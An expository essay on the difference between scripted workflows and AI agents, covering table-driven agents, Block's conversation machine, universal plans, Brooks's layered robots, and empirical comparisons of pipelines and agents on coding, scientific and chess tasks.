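Programmers often extend a script when it fails. Suppose the owners of the invoice script added a branch for every invoice it couldn't handle, until it had a million branches and almost never needed a clerk. None of the definitions so far includes the number of branches, but this program might cope with more situations than many agents do.

A script can in principle match, action for action, any agent that has a limited number of possible percepts, runs for a limited time and makes no random choices, but its size doesn't make it an agent. Nobody could write most of these scripts, so it is more useful to compare the scripts people do write with agents on the same tasks.

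### A table with an entry for every history

Russell and Norvig describe what is probably the largest script anyone could imagine, the table-driven agent. It keeps a list of every percept it has received since it started, looks up the whole list in a table, and carries out the action it finds there. With $|P|$ possible percepts there are $|P|^t$ possible histories of length $t$, so a table for $T$ steps needs

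$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} |P|^t$$

entries. The two-square vacuum cleaner has four possible percepts, since either square can be clean or dirty. Its table needs 4 entries for one step and 4 + 16 = 20 for two. It needs 1,398,100 for ten steps and about 1.47 trillion for twenty. For chess, Russell and Norvig put the number at 10<sup>150</sup> or more, while the observable universe has only around 10<sup>80</sup> atoms.

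Size alone is the wrong measure of whether a script is an agent. The three rules given earlier for this machine produce the same behaviour as a suitably filled table for twenty steps, and they still work on step 21, when the table has run out. If the table were an agent because of its size, the three-rule program would not be one, although nobody watching the two machines during those twenty steps could tell them apart.

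The extra size does make the program harder to maintain. To change how the machine responds to dirt, a programmer can edit one rule, but would have to edit about 733 billion entries in the table, because half of all histories end with a dirty square.

Real scripts can also be long simply because they are repetitive. An invoice script with 10,000 branches, one for each supplier, may do nothing that a single rule and a list of account numbers couldn't. Length matters a little more on the view that agency depends on how a system is described, but even then repetitive branches don't count toward agency, because a short rule covers them.

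The table can even adapt, because each entry depends on everything that has happened so far. For example, the author can enter "left" for any history in which the mouse set off right several times and slid the wrong way. A complete table has an entry for every possible history, so it could pass an intervention test for as long as it runs. But its author would have had to work out the right response to every possible change beforehand.

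### Block's conversation machine

The philosopher Ned Block used a similar table in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that behaviour is not enough for intelligence. He was writing about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell whether it is a person. In Block's thought experiment, programmers first write down every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which the machine's side is sensible. The test then goes like this:

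1. The judge types a remark.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that remark, picks one, and types the reply it contains.
3. The judge types another remark. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three messages so far, picks one, and types the next reply.
4. They continue in this way until the hour is over.

The machine could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because it only searched a list and copied from it. He attributed the intelligence in its replies to the programmers.

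An obvious reply is that nobody could build such a script. Even if the judge had only ten possible remarks at each turn, 100 turns would give 10<sup>100</sup> different conversations. Dennett argued in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) that any real machine that passed a demanding test would have to produce its answers some other way. Stuart Shieber made the point more precise in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), using physical limits on storage. He conceded that passing the test doesn't logically prove intelligence, but argued that it can give statistical evidence so strong that the remaining doubt makes no practical difference.

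Block had anticipated the objection about size. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so his machine only had to be logically possible, not buildable. This seems right as a point about definitions. Dennett and Shieber are also right that if we meet a machine that converses well, we have no reason to worry that it might be a lookup table.

Block's argument concerns intelligence, but it also applies to agency. If a table copied every action of the language model that calls tools, someone who judges agency only by behaviour would have to count both as agents. Someone who requires an agent to work out its own course of action could deny that the table is one, because its author settled every choice before it started. The disagreement is about where the choices came from, so adding more entries to the table won't resolve it.

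### The dispute over universal plans

In the late 1980s, robotics researchers argued about whether a less extreme version of the table could work in practice. Marcel Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a planning program should work out, before the robot starts, what to do in every situation it might meet on the way to its goal. The robot then only has to check which situation it is in. If somebody knocks over the tower of blocks it is building, the robot doesn't need a new plan, because the existing one already covers fallen blocks.

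Matthew Ginsberg replied in 1989 with *Universal Planning: An (Almost) Universally Bad Idea*. His main objection was about size. In a simple version of the argument, a robot has $n$ sensors that each read yes or no, and it always chooses between two actions. It can meet $2^n$ situations, so there are $2^{2^n}$ ways of assigning an action to each one. A plan written in $k$ bits can single out at most $2^k$ of these, so being able to write down any of them takes about $2^n$ bits. Ten sensors require only 1,024 bits, but thirty require more than a billion, and each additional sensor doubles the number.

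Two replies appeared in the same year. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, David Chapman accepted that the counting argument rules out universal plans in general, but argued that it does not rule out reactive systems, because real tasks have structure they can exploit. He described a reactive program that stacked lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a problem Ginsberg had offered as a hard case. Schoppers, in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended universal plans as stores of ready-made responses, which save a robot from working out the same action repeatedly.

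Chapman's answer is the more important. Ginsberg's argument shows that most conceivable policies have no short description, but most conceivable policies are also useless, such as one that brakes only for every third pedestrian. The vacuum cleaner's three rules are short because its task is regular. Counting policies can't establish how many useful tasks are regular enough for a script, which is an empirical question.

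A frozen neural network is rather like a universal plan that nobody wrote. It gives an action for vastly more situations than it has weights. This works only because situations resemble one another, and the network's actions in unfamiliar ones may be bad. The invoice script instead covers only the common cases and sends the rest to a clerk. It needs only a few hundred branches, although thirty yes-or-no facts about each invoice could combine in over a billion ways.

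### Four differences, tried on the invoice script

If size doesn't separate scripts from agents, the usual candidates are who fixed the order of the steps and when, whether results affect later steps, how the system behaves in situations its author didn't foresee, and whether it can reach the same outcome by another route.

The blog post *Workflow vs. Agent* bases the distinction on the order of the steps, specifically on who controls the next action while the system is running. By this test, a program with many branches, retries and even several models that vote is still a script if its developers could have listed all its branches and stopping conditions in advance. Adding branches to the invoice script, even a million of them, would therefore not make it an agent.

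The test becomes harder to apply when a model writes the steps. Suppose a model reads an unusual invoice and drafts a plan to translate it, convert the currency and ask a manager for approval. If ordinary software then carries out the plan unchanged, the post treats this as a workflow that an AI wrote for a single task. If the system can revise the plan partway through, the post calls it agentic. But a programmer can write "if a step fails, ask the model for a new plan" as one more branch of a script. That program is only partly scripted, because the programmer has fixed when the model will make a new plan but the model decides what the plan contains.

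Weber notes that some writers draw the line differently, calling a system autonomous only if a model determines how many model calls a task takes. A plain loop can make this distinction unclear too. If the invoice script has a model read the total and repeats the call until the answer matches the purchase order, nobody can say beforehand how many calls it will make.

Feedback is even less useful for separating scripts from agents. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined the designs of 6,003 public workflows on n8n, a platform where people connect language models to other services by drawing a diagram. Only 23.27% of the workflows were simple chains, and 18.92% contained cycles. The invoice script also has a loop, which it uses for retries. In all these cases the program responds to results, but in a retry loop the result only selects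 from responses that somebody wrote in advance.

The invoice script always has a next step, even in a state its author never foresaw, because it sends anything unrecognised to a clerk. The author expected surprises without foreseeing the particular invoice. An agent also acts in unfamiliar states, and its action may be worse than calling a clerk, so the useful test is whether the response suits the state. Many real workflows lack even a general precaution. Tang and colleagues found error-handling settings or steps in 1,829 of their workflows, but they could trace any of these back to a model's output in only 684. An invoice workflow without such a check might write an incomplete amount into a database and carry on.

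A script can also reach the same end by another route, though this sounds more like the mark of an agent. Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*, built a script to collect breast-scan reports from a medical laboratory's website. It first tries to download the report file directly. If that fails, it looks for the file's address in the page's code, then tries to extract a file that the browser has generated, and finally prints the page to a PDF. Its programmers wrote all four routes. A language-model agent they built for comparison used a ready-made download tool with only two.

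However, a script has only the routes that someone wrote for it. If the laboratory put its reports behind a new menu, all four routes might fail, and the script couldn't invent a fifth. An agent might find the menu and click on it. Of the four candidates, success by a route that nobody wrote is the best evidence of a difference, and it can appear only when the written routes no longer work.

This is also why a policy can match a script on familiar inputs. Engineers could train a network on a million ordinary invoices until it made the same payments as the script. *Workflow vs. Agent* describes a similar case, in which a model has learned a routine of several steps so thoroughly that the workflow is now "inside the weights". Watching the network or the script process another ordinary invoice would not show how it would handle an unusual one.

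### What is settled before the run

Since all four differences come in degrees, some writers, like Foster, place automation on a continuum. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) orders systems by how much of what to do and how to do it is decided at run time rather than fixed by developers at design time. Robotic process automation, such as the invoice script, is at one end, and systems that form and revise their own plans for open-ended goals are at the other. Workflows in which a model fills in some of the steps are in between.

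A single position on this line can leave out much about a system, because its decisions may be made at different times. An invoice workflow might fix the order of its steps and the payment limit at design time, but leave the wording of its e-mails to a model at run time. Another might let a model choose whom to contact but restrict it to approved sentences. Neither is clearly further along the line, and listing the decisions and when each is made would be more informative.

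Mixtures of this kind are common. Most of the business systems that Ali and colleagues saw at a global bank were workflows with some agentic steps. In the n8n workflows, the most common arrangement around a model was ordinary logic both before and after it. Developers also put scripts inside agents. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a system for repairing software, starts from a simple loop in which a model calls tools, and adds fixed phases, a shared record and tools that run without a model. An agent can therefore contain a very large script, which is another reason not to judge a system by how much fixed code it has.

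### Pipelines and agents on the same tasks

The report-collecting experiment compares a script and an agent fairly directly. Both had to download the right reports and no other documents. Schulz and colleagues tested both systems on the same 69 patients, twice, a week apart. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small language model, to decide where to click and what to type.

The script made 5 mistakes in 456 decisions (98.90% accuracy) and the agent made 16 (96.49%). The script took 16 seconds per patient and cost 3 cents per report, while the agent took 207 seconds and cost about 19 cents.

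They also failed in different ways. All five of the script's mistakes were unwanted downloads. The logs showed that it sometimes read the wrong part of a page or read it before it had loaded, and the programmers could correct this. The agent downloaded 11 unwanted documents and missed 5 reports that it should have collected. It missed all five in the first week and none in the second, for reasons that Schulz and colleagues could not explain. (Their paper also gives both systems a perfect score for downloading every expected report, which is hard to reconcile with the five that the agent missed.)

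This is good evidence that a script is the better choice for a routine task on a stable website. It provides very little evidence about the advantage people usually claim for agents, because the website's layout did not change during the experiment. The agent was also weaker and less independent than it might have been, since it ran on a small model and its developers had given the hardest steps to fixed tools.

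In *Agentless* (2024), Xia, Deng and colleagues asked whether developers needed agents to fix software bugs. They wrote a pipeline with three phases in a fixed order, so the language model it uses never chooses what happens next. The model first narrows down the location of the bug, from files to functions to lines. It then writes up to 40 candidate fixes. Finally, the pipeline runs existing tests and a new test the model wrote to reproduce the bug, discards fixes that do badly, and submits the most common of those that remain.

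The pipeline fixed 96 of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems from public software projects, at an average cost of 70 cents per problem. This was the best result among open-source tools at the time. SWE-agent, in which a model chooses its own commands, fixed 69 with a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.62 US dollars per problem. AutoCodeRover-v2, an agent that used the same model as the pipeline, GPT-4o, fixed 92. Some commercial systems did better, and the best fixed 129, but their developers had not released the code.

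The pipeline's weak point was its testing phase. The model wrote tests that appeared to reproduce 213 of the bugs, but only 94 of those tests reported the bug as resolved when Xia and colleagues supplied the correct fix. *PatchPilot* (2025) criticised the pipeline for being unable to go back and reconsider where the bug is, or improve its fixes, when every candidate fails. PatchPilot's own system kept a human-written workflow and added a stage for refining fixes, so the problem was partly a missing branch that a fixed pipeline can include.

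By July 2025, PatchPilot had reached 64.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 hand-checked problems, and a later version of the Agentless pipeline had reached 50.8%. SWE-agent was at about 66% and the leading entry at 75.2%. Martinez and Franch (2025) reported these scores in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* and found that no single kind of design consistently gave the best results. The entries used different language models and dated from different months, so the gaps between their scores don't show how much the design contributed.

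SWE-bench Verified has since turned out to be flawed as well. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, and models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Small differences between a pipeline's score and an agent's score on this benchmark therefore mean little.

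Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, made a better-controlled comparison by testing three system designs on the same 52 tasks and with the same five models. The tasks were in nanophotonics, the engineering of very small structures that control light. Each system had five rounds and one hour to turn a short description of an optical device into a design that worked in a simulation.

In the fixed workflow, the model makes one proposal per round in a set format, and ordinary software checks and simulates it. The structured agent can also read and write files, keep notes and choose its intermediate steps, but it has to use the same simulation interface. The coding agent can write and run simulation code of its own. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

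| Model | Fixed workflow | Structured agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 34 | 35 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 37 | 43 |
| All five, out of 260 | 160 | 127 | 145 |

With the two older Gemini models, letting the model choose its own steps made the results much worse. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the coding agent solved five more tasks than the workflow but used over four times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for. The structured agent never beat the workflow by more than one task. This suggests that letting the model choose the order of the steps helped little by itself, and that the coding agent's advantage came mostly from actions the set interface did not allow.

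The failures support this reading. Errors in code, tools or files caused 50 of the coding agent's 115 failures and none of the workflow's 100. When the agent avoided these errors, it usually met the target. Only 6 of its failures were designs that ran properly but missed their target, compared with 24 of the workflow's.

Zhang and colleagues ran each case only once, so a gap of five tasks could be partly luck. The same model also wrote the program that judged success, so a lenient judge could have raised a score. The structured agent's drop from 27 tasks to 7 with Gemini 2.5 Flash is too large for either problem to explain. Stronger models have come out since, and the coding agent's advantage may be larger with them if the pattern continues.

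*Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) tested whether AI systems could get researchers' published code to run again and reproduce its results. The same model, Qwen3-Coder, consistently succeeded more often inside two agents, OpenCode and Claude Code, than in a workflow that sent it prompts, even when the workflow used its most detailed prompts. Repairing somebody else's code often means trying a change and seeing what breaks next, so it isn't surprising that the agents' freedom to look around helped.

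Developers can also specify more of a task in advance and still use an agent. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) gave an agent the same 12 financial tasks with either brief, vague instructions or instructions that specified file locations and formats. The specific instructions improved results on most tasks at about the same cost, with large gains on jobs such as adding up a client's assets. Several tasks showed no change. Part of the benefit of a script probably comes from somebody having had to think through the task and write it down.

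Comparisons of whole business platforms are much weaker evidence. In the study by Ali and colleagues, the bank's panel watched demonstrations of ten platforms and scored each on nine qualities, including memory, planning and use of tools. These scores are not success rates. The totals ranged widely, but the nine scores rose and fell together so closely that Ali and colleagues suspected a halo effect, in which a good presentation raises every score.

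### What would show a difference of kind

Most of these results are consistent with the view that scripts and agents differ only in degree. Fixed pipelines improve when developers add a stage, agents improve when they get a stronger model or clearer instructions, and which design works better depends on the task.

The table-driven agent also shows that, for any limited set of situations, a large enough script can copy any agent's behaviour, so scripts and agents can't differ in kind in what they can do in those situations. They might differ in kind in how the author's work grows with the number of situations. An author who has to write a new branch for each new situation will soon fall behind, while an agent might handle many new situations without further work.

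An experiment could look for this by comparing an agent with scripts of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 branches. Programmers would finish the scripts first, and someone else would then choose the surprises, such as a renamed button or a supplier who sends a photograph of a handwritten bill. If the larger scripts did steadily better on these surprises and began to catch up with the agent, the difference would be one of degree. Suppose instead that all three scripts failed at about the same rate, because each branch helped only with the case it was written for, while the agent finished many of the tasks by routes that nobody had written or shown it. That would be good evidence of a difference of kind.

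A developer could then give the 10,000-branch script one more branch, which passes any unrecognised case to a language model with access to tools. If that branch helped more than the previous 9,000, the script's size could not explain the improvement.

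## How much an agent can do without reasoning

Programmers can't write a branch for every situation, but systems that go straight from percept to action have done many things that seem to need planning. Robots have found their way around cluttered offices without a map, and neural networks have played strong chess without looking ahead. It is less clear whether the most capable of these systems work without reasoning or reason in a way nobody can see.

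### Brooks's layered robots

Most mobile robots of the early 1980s worked through a fixed sequence. They took in sensor readings, built a model of the room, planned a route through the model, and then moved. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the work differently. He built control systems out of layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour of its own. His 1986 design for a wheeled robot starts with three:

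- Level 0 avoids collisions. One part stops the robot when its sonar detects something straight ahead. Another treats every nearby object as if it pushed the robot away, adds up the pushes, and moves the robot in the resulting direction.
- Level 1 wanders. Every ten seconds or so it picks a random heading and combines it with the pushes from level 0, so the robot goes roughly that way while steering around obstacles.
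- Level 2 explores. It looks for open space in the distance and replaces the random heading with one that leads there.

Brooks envisioned further layers for building maps, noticing changes, and eventually reasoning about objects. Each layer is made of small machines that have a few internal states and send each other short messages along fixed wires. A higher layer can replace or block messages on a lower layer's wire for a set time. When it stops, the lower layer's own messages get through again. Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture.

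Suppose the robot is heading for the far end of a corridor and somebody steps in front of it. Level 0 stops it and turns it away. Level 2 keeps supplying a heading toward the open space, so the robot moves on once the person has passed. The robot has no plan to revise. If level 2 breaks down, the robot still wanders without hitting things.

Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that a robot doesn't need an internal model because the world is its own best model. A stored map of an office becomes wrong when someone moves a chair, but the robot can sense the chair's new position. A later historical review with the same main title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his complaint that critics thought he rejected all representation. He rejected traditional symbolic schemes and explicit goals but allowed "representations which are partial models of the world".

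The design proved hard to extend. Upper layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom could force engineers to redesign the whole controller. Very similar states of the world could also mean different things, which causes trouble for a robot that chooses its next action based on the state of the world.

### Kirsh's reply

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), the philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh responded to Brooks's claim that perhaps 97% of human activity needs no concepts. For Kirsh, a creature has the concept *red* if it can recognise what red things have in common and consider whether other things might be red too. He thought that a surprising amount of activity didn't require concepts in this sense.

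Kirsh's best example of acting without reasoning is a jigsaw puzzle. A player looks for a corner or curve that fits, and can see what is wrong with a piece by trying it in the gap. A correct placement never spoils a later one, so the player doesn't need to think ahead. Kirsh calls such activity situation-determined. It requires that the agent can perceive enough cues from where it is, and that its actions have no irreversibly bad effects later.

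He lists five kinds of activity that fail these conditions:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict;
- responding to things beyond the reach of the senses, such as a future danger;
- seeing a situation from outside one's own position, as when following a new recipe or taking advice;
- solving problems, such as rearranging a refrigerator to fit in a new pot;
- creative activity, including much of language and music.

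Making tea for guests includes some of these harder tasks. Pouring and stirring need little more than good control, but someone first has to work out how many cups to bring and how to stack them for the walk to the parlour.

Kirsh also argued that stored responses would become unmanageable. A hand that had to look up the right grip for every object would need an enormous table, since grips depend on shape, weight, hardness and smoothness. A robot that recognised a drink can by a streak of red could not work out how to pick up a coffee cup. When the standard fixes fail, a radio repairer has to reason about the cause, because the same symptom can call for different repairs.

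The argument about stored responses is less convincing now than the rest because it assumes that a designer has to identify the useful cues and write the responses. A trained network can learn from examples what a can and a cup have in common. The argument from distant events is stronger. If a friend has broken both legs, nothing you see in the street this morning would lead you to expect someone on crutches. A system can handle this only if it stored the news and can apply it to what it now sees.

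Kirsh stressed that an agent can need concepts without needing slow, deliberate thought. A speaker chooses among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds without noticing. If people can think that quickly, a short delay between percept and action is poor evidence that a machine did no thinking.

### Go and chess without looking ahead

Board games are a demanding test of Kirsh's limit, since they involve an opponent and a bad move can't be undone. AlphaGo used a tree search alongside its policy network when it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that the policy network alone, without the search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong open-source program that simulated 100,000 continuations for every move.

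Search still made AlphaGo much stronger. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, a version that used only a policy network scored 1,517, while the full program on one machine scored 2,890. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The complete AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui was rated 3,144, so the newer network alone was almost as strong.

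In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tried to put the results of chess search into a network in advance. They had Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion examples and took the equivalent of about 8,864 days of computing. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's estimates. To choose a move, the network scores each legal move and the program plays the one with the highest score.

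The ratings below come from a tournament among the programs, so they are not comparable with the Go ratings.

| Program | Network names a move | Network scores the options | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer with 270 million parameters | – | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish, the transformer's teacher | – | – | 2,711 |

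A lead of $d$ points means that the stronger player should score

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half. Leela's lead of 440 points over its own best network without search would give it about 93% of the points. Against people playing fast games online, the transformer reached 2,895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs online it reached only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost positions which programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

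Memorised positions can't explain this strength, because the transformer solved 95.4% of a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of their starting positions appeared in training. But the transformer isn't a pure case of acting without reasoning, because scoring thirty moves and choosing the best means comparing possible actions, even if it never examines the opponent's replies.

The largest network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) chooses a move in a single pass. It is rated 2,347 on a scale that sets the earlier transformer at 2,299, and it uses about a thirtieth of that transformer's computation. When the same network instead evaluates the position after each legal move, its rating rises only to 2,385. Most of its strength therefore doesn't depend on comparing moves one by one.

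The transformer played worst in positions it had almost won. Many moves then had nearly the same top score, and since it kept no record of its earlier choices, it could start on one way of winning and switch to another at the next move. Some of these games ended in draws or losses. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that let Stockfish, a program that searches, choose the move when the top five moves all scored above 99%, so Stockfish sometimes finished the transformer's games. A stored plan, even a very short one, would have helped more than better judgement of single positions.

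Much of these networks' skill also comes from earlier search. Stockfish searched to produce the transformer's training examples, and AlphaGo Zero's network learned from games in which the program searched before each move. Systems like these can act without reasoning because they were trained on the results of a lot of earlier reasoning.

### Planning inside a Sokoban network

A network might also have learned to do some of that work itself. Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, is a convenient test of this. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, and whether a first push is good may depend on what happens twenty moves later.

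In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez and colleagues (2019) trained networks to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving them a world model or a planning procedure. The networks repeated their internal computation several times before each move. They rivalled specialised planning systems and did better with extra computing time. This suggests that they planned but doesn't prove it, because a complicated set of learned habits might have produced the same behaviour.

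*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked inside a network of this type, with three layers that each ran three rounds of computation, or ticks, per move. The researchers tested whether the network predicted two things about every square on the board: whether the player would later step onto it, and from which direction, and whether the player would push a box off it, and in which direction.

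Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a given fact from a network's internal numbers. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer kept for one square, and had 160 adjustable parameters, too few to solve a Sokoban puzzle by itself. The probes predicted the player's later moves and pushes far better than similar probes that received only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

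Over successive ticks, these routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. Sometimes the network first formed a short route that ran into an obstacle, then replaced it with a longer one. In 1,000 games, Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more ticks. The probes' predictions of the network's later behaviour improved over those ticks, as one would expect if it was still planning.

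A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues next changed the network's internal numbers. They made 200 puzzles in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never step here" to the squares on the short path, and its pattern for the right direction to the start of the long path. They counted a trial as a success if the network then solved the puzzle the long way. As a control, they added patterns of similar size from untrained probes.

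| Layer changed | Player takes the long path | Control | Box takes the long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random probes used as controls varied widely in their results, but the trained probes were consistently more successful. The internal routes therefore affect what the network does. They appeared at about the same stage of training as the network's ability to benefit from extra time.

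Whether this counts as planning depends on what else the term requires. Bush and colleagues require an agent to form plans, to evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and to let them influence its actions. Their evidence that the agent forms plans and that these influence its actions is strong. Their evidence for evaluation is weaker, because it consists mostly of individual examples in which the agent replaces a poor route with a better one. Still, it is not obvious why a system that only retrieved a finished answer would improve its route tick by tick.

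Anyone who saw only this network's inputs, moves and ordinary logs would have called it a non-reasoning agent. A plan is also relatively easy to find in this network, because its internal numbers have the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

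### What a capable agent must have learned

Researchers have to probe each new network separately. Two mathematical results instead describe what *any* agent must have learned if it performs well enough across enough situations.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision in each of many altered versions of its environment. They assume that the agent knows what has been changed and that its decision doesn't affect the environment. They prove that, apart from some finely balanced exceptions, if the agent always makes the best decision under a large enough set of changes, its decisions determine the causal model of everything that affects its success. Nearly optimal decisions determine the model approximately.

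An agent's decisions can reveal a causal fact. Suppose an agent bets on whether the grass will be wet and wins a point if it is right. Only the agent knows the probability $q$ that switching on the sprinkler wets the grass. An experimenter announces that she will keep the grass dry with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise switch on the sprinkler. The chance of wet grass is then $(1-\lambda)q$, and a good agent changes its bet from wet to dry when this falls to one half. If it changes its bet at $\lambda = 0.375$, then $q$ must be $0.5/0.625 = 0.8$. The proof uses many such points where the bet changes to reconstruct the whole model.

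The assumption that decisions have no effect on the environment suits a system that labels images or makes forecasts, but it excludes the closed loops that matter most for agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers these loops and presents its result partly as an answer to Brooks. It assumes an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always tell which state it is in, every state is reachable from every other, and the probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ never changes.

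The agent receives a goal as well as a percept. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent must succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who has the agent's policy can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each probability, with an error of at most

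$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\left(1-P_{ss'}(a)\right)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If the true probability is 0.5 and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals of 11 steps, 0.07 for 101 steps, and 0.02 for 1,001 steps. For an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals of 101 steps, the error is still at most 0.22.

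The proof works by offering the agent choices between two incompatible goals. For example, a lever might open a door with an unknown probability, and the agent will pull it 100 times. Before it starts, it must press either a red button, which commits it to the door opening at most $k$ times, or a green one, which commits it to more than $k$. When $k$ is small, a good agent presses green. As $k$ rises, it changes to red at about the number of openings it should expect. If it changes at 70, the lever works about 70% of the time. An imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the two goals are almost equally likely, but a longer series of pulls narrows the range of doubtful cases.

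Richens and colleagues also tested a version of this method in a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities as long as the agents did well on average over long goals.

A second theorem shows why the length of the goals matters. If every goal has to be met immediately after the first action, even a perfect agent's policy puts no useful limit on any of the probabilities. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, and that action might work 90% of the time or 10%.

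The theorem also does not cover narrow agents. A level 0 robot only avoids obstacles, and the frozen game-playing policy only tries to raise one score. Neither can be given the different goals that the proof uses to query an agent. Brooks's claim therefore still holds for systems like his own, but not for an agent that has to pursue many long goals in one environment. Such an agent can also neglect rare events, because the permitted error can be large compared with their probability.

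An agent needs less causal knowledge to reach new goals than to cope with a changed environment. A robot that knows an action lights a warning lamp and stops a motor can plan with that knowledge, even if it doesn't know whether one effect causes the other. But if someone unscrews the lamp, the robot needs to know whether the lamp's lighting is what stops the motor, because otherwise it can't predict whether the action will still work.

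*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the second result to agents that cannot observe everything, a case that Richens and colleagues had left open. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the result as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and as a reason to train language models to predict how software environments will respond. The theorem only partly supports that project, because it shows that a sufficiently general policy already contains such predictions, not that an agent needs a separate component to make them.

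### Having a world model and using one

A sufficiently general agent must have a world model in the theorem's sense, but it need not reason with it. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy encodes a model, and explicitly don't claim that the agent uses it to plan. For example, a table-driven agent could have a table that lists the best action for every goal and every history. The lever questions would work on this agent as well as on any other, so we could recover the probabilities from the table's entries. Yet the agent would never predict anything, and would choose each action with a single lookup.

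The difference is easy to miss because people use "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. Some of these are separate programs that a planner queries repeatedly. In the theorem, a world model is only a set of probabilities that an outsider could extract.

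The Sokoban experiments come closer to showing that the player uses its internal route. When Bush and colleagues changed that route, the player went another way, so the route helped produce the move. The theorem applies to far more systems, but it can't provide that kind of evidence about any of them. For a frozen policy, the two questions have to be answered separately, one by testing how well it handles new goals and the other by examining what its internal computation does.

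### Language models with written reasoning on and off

Researchers can test how a language model acts without written reasoning. In 2022, Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between short written thoughts and actions. They compared it with an "act-only" version that used the same model, PaLM, and the same worked examples with the thoughts removed.

In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks that can take more than 50 steps, the best prompt with thoughts succeeded in 71% of games and the best act-only prompt in 45%. Without thoughts, the model often failed to break the task into parts or lost track of what it had already done. In WebShop, where the model had to find and buy a product that matched a description, it succeeded 40% of the time with thoughts and 30% without. In HotpotQA, a set of questions that require looking up several facts, the difference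 was under two percentage points.

PaLM had no special training in reasoning or using tools, so this comparison is now mostly of historical interest. Anthropic ran a later one on τ-bench in March 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could answer with or without reasoning at length first. In τ-bench, a model talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings or orders, and has to follow a company's written rules.

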